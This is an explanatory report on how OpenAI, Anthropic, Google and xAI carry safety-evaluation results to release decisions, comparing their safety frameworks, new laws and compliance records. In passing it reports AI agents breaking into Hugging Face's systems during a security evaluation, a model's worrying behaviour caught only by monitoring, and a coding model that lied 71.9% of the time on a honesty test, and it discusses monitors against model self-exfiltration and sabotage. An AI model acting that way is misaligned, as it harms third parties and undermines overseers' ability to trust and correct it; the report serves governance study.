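# Keeping the leaders of frontier AI developers committed to safety evaluation

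## How safety evaluation reaches the executives who decide on a release

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Before they release a new model, they test it for danger, which is called safety evaluation. Some tests check for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into a well-defended computer network. Others check for harmful behaviour, such as deceiving users or exceeding permissions, or whether the protections around the model hold up under attack. Researchers run the tests, but executives use the results to decide whether to release the model, release it with restrictions, delay it or stop work on it. A go/no-go decision is a choice of this kind made at a set point.

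Many developers have published rules for release decisions in documents generally called safety frameworks. A framework sets out which risks the developer tests for, what results call for extra protection, and who decides. Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer must put specified safeguards in place. Safeguards reduce the chance of harm, for example by training the model to refuse certain requests, blocking those requests with filters, limiting who gets access, or protecting the model from theft.

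METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, proposed safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published the first one that September. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed in December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. Twelve companies had published one by the end of 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All of this was voluntary. Legal duties began in August 2025, when the European Union's AI Act started to apply to general-purpose models. A California law that requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it took effect in January 2026.

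### From training to release

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is a convenient example because OpenAI published an unusual amount about the model's last month of development.

Developers start testing a model while it is still in training, using saved copies known as snapshots or checkpoints. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos 5.1 describes tests on several snapshots, so that the final judgement rests on the trend as well as the last score. Some of these tests use a version with the safeguards removed, since a model that refuses to answer looks less able than it is. A test can still miss abilities that users later find ways to draw out, so OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the version in force during Astra's training, treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

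The decisive tests of Astra took a few days in early August. On the night of 6 August OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" ability in cybersecurity, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Critical is the higher of the framework's two thresholds, and roughly means that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. A model at the lower threshold, "High", needs adequate safeguards before release, while one at Critical also needs them during development, even if the company never plans to sell it. The August result therefore affected training immediately. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow work on the model until the safeguards were ready, and that it had told the US administration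 about the delay.

Next, the developer's own engineers use the new model, often as an agent that writes and runs code, before any customer sees it. A model that can break into computers is already a hazard at this stage. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a new gate here, a point that a model may not pass without a decision. Astra had to pass tests of alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) before employees could use it, and its use was then restricted for a period before wider access.

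Anthropic had set up something similar a few months earlier. It held Claude Mythos Preview for a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use as an agent, a step highlighted by the think tank IST in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. Staff from several teams ran about a dozen assessments in parallel. The review found no sign of a coherent hidden goal. It also missed the most worrying behaviour, which was discovered only once employees were using the model under monitoring, according to *Section 4a*, an outside summary of the model's system card. A day of testing is much better than none, but this case suggests that a review before internal use cannot replace monitoring afterwards.

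Release can come in steps. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a plan under which a group of testers would get the model's most advanced cybersecurity functions first. Anthropic decided against general release of Mythos Preview and gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive work. At release, the developer publishes a system card, its report on how it tested the model and what safeguards it applied. Anthropic also issues a Risk Report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models and its reasons for going ahead.

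### What a result looks like

Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Mythos 5.1 in-house. Outside groups, including METR, also tested versions of the model and contributed findings to the launch decision.

Safety evaluations rarely produce a clear pass or fail. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long tasks about planning how to acquire a dangerous virus, both above the 0.80 that Anthropic had set as the mark of notable ability. In another test, the model had to design DNA fragments that would get past the screening of companies that make DNA to order. It met every criterion for one pathogen out of ten, which was below the lower of two levels of concern, and Anthropic doubts that the test is a good proxy for real biology. Human experts also disagreed about the model's help, which two chemists rated as comparable to that of a knowledgeable specialist and a third rated 0 out of 4.

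Anthropic concluded from this evidence that the model "may cross" its threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons, and it applied the matching safeguards as a precaution. OpenAI did much the same with Astra in August, when it acted on a danger it could not rule out. But a score of 0.81 does not require this caution, and a team under pressure could interpret the same numbers less cautiously without falsifying anything.

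### How it travels upward

At OpenAI, testing staff put the results of the automated tests in a Capabilities Report and submit it to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders from different departments. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for deeper study, which may include laboratory trials or outside assessors. If the group finds that the model has crossed a threshold, staff prepare a Safeguards Report. This lists the ways severe harm could occur, the protection against each, the evidence that the protection works, and the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. The group then recommends deployment, more testing or stronger safeguards.

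The recommendation goes to OpenAI's chief executive or someone the chief executive names. Whoever receives it makes the go/no-go decision and accepts the remaining risk on the company's behalf. The board's Safety and Security Committee can call for reports and review decisions, and the board may reverse those decisions. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI also writes down why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what could make that reasoning fail, in order to meet its legal duties.

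The advisory group can do little more than advise. Company leadership appoints its members, for one-year terms, and its chair, and may make a decision without consulting the group. OpenAI says explicitly that the group cannot "filibuster". The group also commits to keeping the further steps it recommends as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, specialists draft the Risk Report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, then approve the report and settle any plans that depend on it. The board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, normally learn of the decision afterwards, but their approval is required when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument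 that rival developers' models pose much of the same risk anyway. The Trust can also ask for an outside review of a Risk Report, a power added in version 3.2 of the policy in April 2026. At least 200 employees receive the report without redactions, which makes it harder for executives to hide a bad finding.

Both companies, then, have a working process for getting safety test results to the chief executive, who makes the final decision unless the board steps in. The results lose detail as they are summarized along the way. Whoever writes the summary makes part of the decision, because a disagreement among three chemists may reach the chief executive only as a phrase like "may cross the threshold".

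### What executive commitment means

Executive commitment here means leaders' willingness to give evaluation time, money and authority, and to act on results even when doing so is against their interests. Nobody outside the company can observe this willingness directly, but outsiders can sometimes observe what leaders do.

The simplest sign of leaders' commitment is how many days testers get and whether a launch date shortens that time. Another is how much staff and computing power they get. After the August finding, OpenAI extended its automatic monitoring of models in training and testing. It estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the monitoring takes computing power equal to roughly 20% of that used to run the monitored models. The company could have used that capacity for research or for customers.

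Authority to delay is harder to judge from documents, since an organization chart can overstate or understate it. OpenAI's advisory group cannot veto a release. But when the new monitoring system raises its most serious alarm, OpenAI expects the on-call safety, security and research teams to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This gives staff well below the chief executive formal authority to stop an experiment, but not to block a product release.

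The most telling sign is that a developer acts on an unwelcome result. In August 2026 OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. OpenAI cited "great cost and delays to frontier research" but did not quantify them.

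Adopting a process is far more common than following it when doing so hurts the developer. All twelve frameworks that METR compared contain some provision for accountability, but only nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. A developer with such conditions can still run tests for years without learning much about whether it would act on them, because no one has to do anything beyond the testing while its models stay below every threshold. OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023. Its pause in August 2026 was the first time it had halted any part of development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

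Even that episode is hard to read as a test of the framework. A few weeks before, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the break-in, but that it had made them more urgent. Because the public embarrassment and the crossed threshold both gave OpenAI reason to act at nearly the same time, outsiders can't tell whether the threshold alone would have been enough. The sacrifice was also limited, since product work and most research continued, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*.

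### Why commitment is fragile

When an executive delays a release, revenue arrives later, engineers wait, and a rival may launch first. The delay may prevent an accident, but nobody can observe an accident that did not happen, and the result looks the same if the model was harmless all along. Leaders therefore get prompt, vivid evidence of the drawbacks of caution and almost none of its benefits, which makes it hard for them to stay cautious.

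OpenAI defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Most victims of such an event would also have no connection with the company and no say in the release. Executives would still have some self-interest in preventing harm, since OpenAI notes in its framework that a model with Critical cyber ability could attack the developer's own infrastructure, but that self-interest covers only part of the risk.

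Competition makes this worse. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, said of OpenAI's pause that "everyone has an incentive to work at breakneck speed" and that slowing down voluntarily "worsens your positioning in the race", in remarks that eWeek reprinted. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause alone, the least careful will set the pace and the world may end up less safe. That may well be right, but a company keen to launch would make the same argument, and an outsider has little means of knowing whether it reflects concern for safety or eagerness to launch. Anthropic acknowledges that its own safety goals can require sacrifices and run "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities", and it publishes those goals partly to make them harder to drop.

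No single kind of evidence can settle what, if anything, holds leaders to their rules under these conditions. Company rules and laws record what leaders have promised or must do, but a promise predicts little until keeping it has required a sacrifice. Compliance records are closer to evidence of conduct, but developers write most of them, and few results have been bad enough to require a sacrifice. Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause and OpenAI's troubles in 2026 are documented well enough to trace causes, though only in two companies. Formal models can isolate the effect of competition on safety effort if one accepts their assumptions about what executives want. Experiments on managers can separate cause from coincidence in a way that company histories cannot, but the managers in them face no launch date or shareholders. Other organisations and hazardous industries provide decades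 of evidence from real deadlines and accidents. However, their technologies changed slowly enough for people to learn from the last accident before the next design was in use, while frontier developers release new models every few months.

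## What company rules and laws require of leaders

At both OpenAI and Anthropic, the chief executive has the main say over whether to release a model. The companies' rules differ more on who can stop a release, who can rewrite the rules, and what leaders may do when a rival is less careful. Laws in California and the European Union now require developers to put much of this in writing, but largely let them choose who decides.

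### Who can stop the chief executive

Under the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI adopted in April 2025, the Safety Advisory Group itself approves threat models, which are accounts of how a model could lead to severe harm, and decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. Coverage matters because a model outside the framework needs no safety decision under it. On releases, the group can only advise the chief executive, who also controls the resources for carrying out the framework, including any extra work on safeguards.

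Under OpenAI's framework, only the full board can overrule the chief executive, and the board's Safety and Security Committee has only powers of review. Two months before the framework was published, OpenAI said in an update for the Paris AI summit that the committee had "the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved". The framework does not mention this power. The committee may still hold it under another document, but an employee with an objection could not tell from the framework whether convincing the committee would be enough to delay a launch.

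OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, after the Astra result and the Hugging Face break-in. Most of the text dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems the company was building, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by early December. It confirmed Astra's Critical rating under the existing framework on 1 September, and in November it gave the same rating to a model for vetted security specialists, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. The April 2025 rules therefore still seem to apply.

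This is awkward because OpenAI wrote those rules before it had a Critical model, and expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It also committed to halting further development of a Critical model until it had specified good enough safeguards, but the framework's examples of safeguards cover only levels up to High. OpenAI has since described its safeguards for Critical models in separate announcements. In effect, its leaders decided what safeguards Astra needed when they already had it and wanted to release it, which is the kind of pressure that writing rules in advance should avoid.

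At Anthropic, the chief executive shares the final decision with the Responsible Scaling Officer, and the policy has no procedure for resolving disagreements between them. The officer's job is unusually broad. It includes approving model releases, interpreting the policy, proposing changes to it, checking major contracts against it and handling reports that someone has broken it. To limit this conflict of interest, Anthropic lets staff report suspected violations to at least one executive who does not answer to the officer. Staff must also be able to take complaints about the officer's own conduct to a board member, and the board receives a quarterly summary of all such reports.

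The policy requires approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust when the argument from rivals' models, which it calls "marginal risk" analysis, matters enough to a decision. It also does not specify who judges whether the argument matters enough. The chief executive and the officer seem likely to make that judgement, in which case they would determine whether their own decision needs approval.

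Outside reviewers can comment on Anthropic's Risk Reports but have no vote on its decisions. Anthropic must commission a review if a report covers a model that can automate AI research to a specified degree and the public version leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the Trust must approve the choice of reviewers. They see almost the full report and have 30 days to comment publicly. Their comments may come after the board and Trust have finished their own review, though Anthropic hopes to change the order. About once a year, a separate outside review checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

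| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group | In-house specialists, with comments from colleagues and usually outside experts |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Who can overrule | The board | The board and the Trust, when marginal risk is a major argument; the policy sets out no other veto |
| Who is told | The board's Safety and Security Committee; employees may request a summary | The board and the Trust, after the decision; at least 200 employees see the full report |
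| Who can change the rules | Company leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | The board, after consulting the Trust |

The last row may matter as much as the others, since a leader who finds a rule inconvenient can try to change it. OpenAI handles changes to its framework the same way it handles releases, in that the advisory group makes a recommendation and leadership decides. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer can only propose changes, so the board has more control over the rules than over most individual decisions.

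Anthropic issued five versions of its safety policy between February and July 2026. Many of the changes were small, but one in July altered the threshold for automated AI research. Under version 3.1, a model could cross the threshold if AI's help made progress twice as fast as it would otherwise have been. Version 3.4 excludes one such case, in which AI dramatically speeds up research but other factors keep overall progress constant or slow it. Anthropic argues that the threshold should capture the start of runaway self-improvement, and that steady progress is not good evidence of it. This argument is reasonable, but the threshold also determines when outside review becomes compulsory and when the company's remaining promises to delay apply, so a technical change to its definition can postpone several duties at once.

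The same update requires Anthropic to give a completely unredacted Risk Report to at least 200 employees, whereas previously all staff with regular clearance were entitled to one. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some information. Regular staff still receive a version with minimal redactions.

### What leaders may do when a rival is less careful

Both companies' rules depend partly on what competitors do. OpenAI's competitor clause lets it relax its safeguards if another frontier developer produces a model with High or Critical ability and does not protect it comparably. OpenAI's reasoning is that such a model raises the danger the world already faces, and limits how much OpenAI can reduce that danger by being careful. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then lower the safeguards it requires in that area of ability, such as cybersecurity, on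 three conditions:

- **Overall risk.** OpenAI must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. This condition leaves the most room for argument. If one dangerous model is already available with weak protection, a second may add little, and the next developer can make the same case for a third.
- **Disclosure.** OpenAI must publicly acknowledge that it is making the adjustment. Outsiders can check this more easily than anything else in the clause.
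- **A relative minimum.** OpenAI must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim. This stops OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but a rival with hardly any safeguards would set a very low minimum.

Fortune (2025) reported that experts disagreed about the 2025 changes and noted that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk". OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the conditions as a way to respond to a changing industry while staying ahead of the developer that prompted the change.

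Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions when it doesn't use the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether ordinary safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models and any public evidence of how those companies protect them. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, but it doesn't have to announce this comparison as a change to its requirements. A leader could therefore cite a careless rival through the normal process with less publicity than the clause would bring.

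Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause in February 2026 so that it would not have to stop while other developers continued. Three narrower promises remain in an appendix to its policy.

If Anthropic has or is about to have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and release until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead.

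Anthropic also promises to delay if its competitors are careful. The promise applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or is close to having one, can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk. Anthropic will then match or exceed their overall protection, as far as it can tell, and hold back its own highly capable models until it does.

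Anthropic's remaining promise applies when a competitor adopts a significantly better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will then make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything in the meantime.

Both promises to delay depend on the term "highly capable", which refers to the threshold for automated AI research that Anthropic revised in July. A model could be very dangerous in biology or cybersecurity without triggering either promise. The promises also don't cover a close race with at least one careless competitor, where the pressure to launch is likely to be strongest. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases, but this doesn't require its leaders to pause.

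The two approaches also differ when evidence about a rival is unclear. OpenAI needs proof before it can relax its safeguards, so on paper they stay in place. Anthropic's duty to delay begins only when there is clear or strong evidence, so its leaders are free to proceed. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. OpenAI's written rule is stricter on this point, although its leadership still decides whether the proof is good enough.

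### How demanding the promises are

A rule can apply to the right people and still require little of them. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but does not define how much risk is acceptable. The newsletter AI Lab Watch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the 2025 version clearly better than its predecessor but objected that the sections on safeguards specified no level of assurance, which made the framework "not much of a commitment" in substance. This criticism of the text seems right, because two chief executives could look at the same evidence, reach opposite decisions and both comply.

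Anthropic's policy is more specific about procedure than about results. It sets out what the industry should do to keep catastrophic risk low, and what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others. The company promises some lasting protections, such as keeping its safeguards against its models helping with biological weapons at least as strong as they are now. For the most advanced models, though, its firmest duties are to investigate the risk, publish its reasoning and tell the right people. It describes the goals in its safety roadmap as "not hard commitments" but public targets on which it will grade itself. A chief executive could follow this policy closely and still release a model that most outside experts thought too risky, but would have to defend the decision in writing.

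Weak safety frameworks are common across the industry. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in hazardous industries. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks and how they govern that process, including whether they have defined how they make go/no-go decisions. Total scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 52%, so companies could have made up a good part of the shortfall without new research. Almost no company had stated in numbers how much risk it would tolerate, or which abilities would make it pause development.

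These scores measure what companies had written down by late 2025, so a company could score well with a document nobody follows, or badly despite good habits. Anthropic has since replaced its policy. Still, a missing risk limit matters in practice, because staff who want to stop a release have no agreed figure to point to.

### What the laws add

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using over 10^26 computing operations. Such a company must publish a framework and follow it. Among other things, the framework must explain how the company reviews risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model or use it extensively inside the company, and what internal governance ensures that these reviews happen.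 If the company materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

The law requires large developers to give staff who assess catastrophic risk an anonymous way to raise concerns. Developers must share those reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with anyone a report accuses. This makes it harder for leaders to say that nobody told them about a problem, but the law does not require a particular person to decide on a release or a particular test result to stop one. The state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. For a company with the minimum revenue of $500 million, that is 0.2% of a year's sales, so a single fine would probably cost less than a delayed launch. Public exposure and the risk of further litigation may have a larger effect.

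New York's RAISE Act, which was amended to be close to the Californian law, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The act requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

The European rules regulate more of how companies make decisions. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum for a company with €10 billion in turnover is €300 million. A board would find that much harder to ignore than California's penalty.

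Developers can use the voluntary Code of Practice to show that they meet these duties. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to develop, release or use a model only if they judge its large-scale risks to be acceptable. They also agree to assign responsibility for overseeing, managing and monitoring risks and for checking that the process works, and to give the people responsible enough resources. The Code comes closer than the other laws and codes here to requiring a go/no-go decision. The company still chooses its own standard of acceptable risk, though the Commission can question it.

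OpenAI has fitted such duties around its existing hierarchy. Its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, makes one subsidiary, OpenAI OpCo, responsible for complying with the Californian law and another, OpenAI Ireland, responsible for the European code. The Irish company's board oversees large-scale risks for EU purposes, but the document does not describe any power for the board to block a release. For details of who decides on a release, the document refers readers to the Preparedness Framework, which gives the decision to OpenAI's chief executive.

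### Separate documents for the law

California requires developers to follow the framework they publish, so it matters which document counts as that framework. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the law instead of using its Responsible Scaling Policy. Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, objected that the new framework was a weaker alternative and contained nothing binding on internal deployment, meaning the company's use of its own models. He also said Anthropic was the first company to separate its legal framework from its safety policy in this way. Zvi Mowshowitz discussed Calvin's criticism in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

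Internal deployment is an important omission because staff use the newest models before customers do. If Anthropic broke a promise about internal use that appeared only in its voluntary policy, California would have a weaker basis for penalizing it. The attorney general might argue that the voluntary policy also counts as a framework under the law, but Anthropic has made that argument harder to win.

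Anthropic gives two reasons for keeping its voluntary policy separate from its compliance document. It wants the voluntary policy to focus on the worst dangers rather than expand to cover every legal obligation. It also uses "catastrophic risk" to mean something like a threat to human survival or the collapse of global systems, while the legal definition starts at a much lower level of harm. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the compliance document as necessary for flexibility. Amodei also pointed out that Anthropic had supported SB 53 when AI regulation was unpopular, and had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed.

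Companies have two reasonable arguments for keeping a voluntary safety policy separate from a compliance document, but neither explains why the compliance document should have no binding rules on internal use. Anthropic could have kept two documents and put such rules in both. The first argument is for flexibility. If every published promise could lead to a fine, company lawyers would advise making fewer, and the voluntary policies might shrink to the legal minimum. The second is that the documents define risks differently. OpenAI's compliance document covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, far below the level of "severe harm" in its Preparedness Framework.

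OpenAI has made a similar split. It calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, and names the Frontier Governance Framework as the one that meets its Californian duties. The Frontier Governance Framework covers internal use in some cases, for risks from a model getting around human oversight. Its process for changes is also more formal than the Preparedness Framework's. The legal department oversees updates, and the board's Safety and Security Committee and the Irish board see any material change. OpenAI must assess the document at least once a year and, under the European code, draw up a plan to fix any failure to follow it.

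At both companies, the law applies most directly to the document the company wrote to satisfy it, and leaders have more freedom over the one that contains their more ambitious promises. Either document can establish who has authority over a release, but outsiders can't learn from it whether anyone uses that authority. OpenAI's board may have privately reversed several of the chief executive's decisions, or none, and the text of the framework would be the same.

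## How far developers have followed their own evaluation rules

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight safety promises to the White House, and nine more companies signed up over the following year. The first promise was to have staff and outside experts test models for dangers such as help with weapons or hacking. Others covered reporting test results, sharing information about risks, and protecting model weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run a model. The White House attached no penalties and set up no way to check what companies did. The promises are therefore a useful early test of how companies behave when little except their reputation gives them a reason to comply.

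### Scoring the White House promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the wording of the eight promises. Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, and the whole team settled disagreements. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described.

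The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed that September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' business practices already fitted the promises better. If so, the scores are weak evidence of whether making a promise changed what companies did.

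The scores on individual indicators are more informative than the averages. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps to market them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had tested for every kind of risk that the promise listed. OpenAI had the highest overall score but did not earn the point for empowering trust and safety teams, the indicator closest to executive commitment. That point required evidence that such a team existed and had adequate resources or authority, and only Google and Inflection earned it.

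Security of model weights had the lowest average score of any promise, at 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. (The paper's results section gives the average as 22.9%, but it also reports that eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks, which makes 22.9% impossible.) But a zero is weak evidence of bad security, because a company that protects its weights well has good reasons not to publish the details.

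Only one of the eight promises was about publishing information, so a company could keep the other seven in private and still score badly. The average score of 53% therefore doesn't mean that companies broke 47% of their promises.

Some scores are also too generous. Companies averaged 92% on the promise to mark AI-made audio and images, partly because those that make neither got the points automatically. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The promises were so vague that the two scorers initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 pairs, or about 24%, compared with about 50% if they had each tossed a coin.

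The study best measures whether a company could point to public evidence that it had kept its promises. Its evidence is nearly two years old, and most of the promises it covers were not about evaluation.

### Grading the tests that companies run

A more recent comparison, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), grades nine AI companies twice a year. It is published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology. Seven outside experts set the grades for the July 2026 edition, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. One of the index's six categories, risk assessment, covers the tests companies have run on their current flagship models, not what they have promised. Another grades their safety frameworks.

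The institute also sent the companies a survey in April. Four of the nine, including xAI, did not answer. The table shows the five companies that have published frameworks.

| | Grade for risk assessment | Grade for safety framework | Company's own account of its framework | Longest access for an outside tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | Substantially implemented | Not stated |
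| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | Implementation in progress | Two to three weeks |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | Fully implemented | Two to three weeks |
| Meta | D+ | C- | Substantially implemented | Not stated |
| xAI | D- | D | No answer | No answer |

The two grades are never more than one step apart. If companies wrote impressive frameworks and then neglected the testing, the grades in the first column should be much worse than those in the second. This is only mildly reassuring, because the experts chose their own weights for the indicators, and one who thinks well of a company may mark it up in both categories. They also graded tests against their own idea of good practice rather than each company's rules, so a company could fully follow a modest framework and still get a D.

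The companies' own accounts are more direct evidence of whether they follow their rules. OpenAI said it was still putting its framework into practice more than two years after publishing the first version. Google DeepMind was the only company to report full implementation. Nobody outside the companies has checked these answers, and a company that interprets "implemented" strictly will look worse than one that interprets it loosely. OpenAI did at least admit that some of what its framework describes was not yet in place.

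The experts found gaps at all the leading companies. None had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model under review. Such a trial measures how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, or a safe stand-in for it, by comparing people who use the model with people who don't. Anthropic had run these trials on Claude Opus 4.6 but not on its successor, Opus 4.7. It rated the newer model's alignment as similar and its abilities as below those of Mythos Preview, so it may have seen little to gain from repeating the trials.

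No company had published an independent review of its own dangerous-capability tests either. Outside groups do test models, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay at least some of them, and the developer usually controls what it publishes about the results in its own documents. Timing was also a weakness at OpenAI, which reported that outsiders finished testing GPT-5.5 only after staff across the company were using it. Meta reported that its outside tests were complete before broad internal use.

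The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies tell it and has to assume their official reports are true. Some companies also reject the standard. Mistral, the French developer that came last in the institute's index, said the index did not suit its approach of releasing models for anyone to download and modify, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

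### Three disputed releases

The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks companies' safety promises and looks for violations, has the best available record of what happened when a rule stood in the way of a launch, which averages and grades can't show. Brittney Gallagher sets out the group's case against several developers in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Three of the disputes concern releases that went ahead even though a rule arguably required the developer to do more.

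In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first model it had rated High in cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that under the Preparedness Framework this rating called for safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI began its safety report by announcing that it was activating the safeguards for that rating. On page 29, it conceded that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

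In its defence, OpenAI said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had intended to require misalignment safeguards only when a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to pursue a task for a long time without human help. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, both examined the wording and concluded that it was not ambiguous.

OpenAI's interpretation makes some technical sense. The company told the Future of Life Institute that strong hacking skills remove one obstacle to a model copying itself out of the company or sabotaging research, but that the model would also need long-range autonomy and a tendency to do such things. By the spring, OpenAI was also addressing the danger by monitoring all its standard internal coding agents for signs of misalignment.

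But OpenAI also said it had no robust way to measure long-range autonomy. A safeguard that applies only after a test result nobody can obtain may never apply. In its report on GPT-5.5 a few months later, OpenAI said it did not "currently have evidence" of the autonomy needed for such an attack, which is weaker than testing for it properly and finding it absent. A cautious company would have assumed the ability was present until it could show otherwise, as OpenAI did with Astra's cyber abilities in August.

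Google's dispute began in the same month. On 12 February it released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model spends longer reasoning before it answers. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", but it published none with the release.

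When The Midas Project asked why, a Google spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model still applied. Asked a further question, Google added that it had run extra safety evaluations that confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along. If so, the public had used an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google cited tests of the old one.

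Google's first answer seems weak regardless of the underlying model. The rule depends on performance, and it is hard to call an increase from 31% to 85% immaterial, even on a puzzle test that does not measure dangerous abilities. Google's second answer, if true, is a much better defence, because the rule as quoted requires evaluations but does not mention publishing them. Google later reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro, tested in Deep Think mode, was below its alert levels for several risks, including automated AI research and harmful manipulation. The most likely failure is therefore that Google did not disclose its tests, although outsiders can't confirm when it ran them.

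In later answers to the institute's survey, Google said it considered Gemini 3.0 Pro its last "new" flagship model under its framework, even though 3.1 Pro had followed. It also said it had made very minor changes to 3.1 Pro between the final tests and the release, and had left those changes out of the public summary. Google publishes its fullest safety reports for models it regards as new. A company can therefore reduce how much it has to explain by describing a large improvement as an update, whatever tests it runs.

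The third dispute concerns xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In August 2025 xAI published a framework in which it said it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of whether a model will contradict its own beliefs when pressured to. One week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time on the test.

xAI's explanation was that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that dishonesty is arguably more dangerous in a model that acts as an agent, writing and running code, than in one that only chats. That seems right, since a coding agent that misreports what it has done can leave a flaw in a working system. An exemption for coding models might still be defensible if xAI had written one into the framework, but it gave this reason for a model that it released a week after setting the limit.

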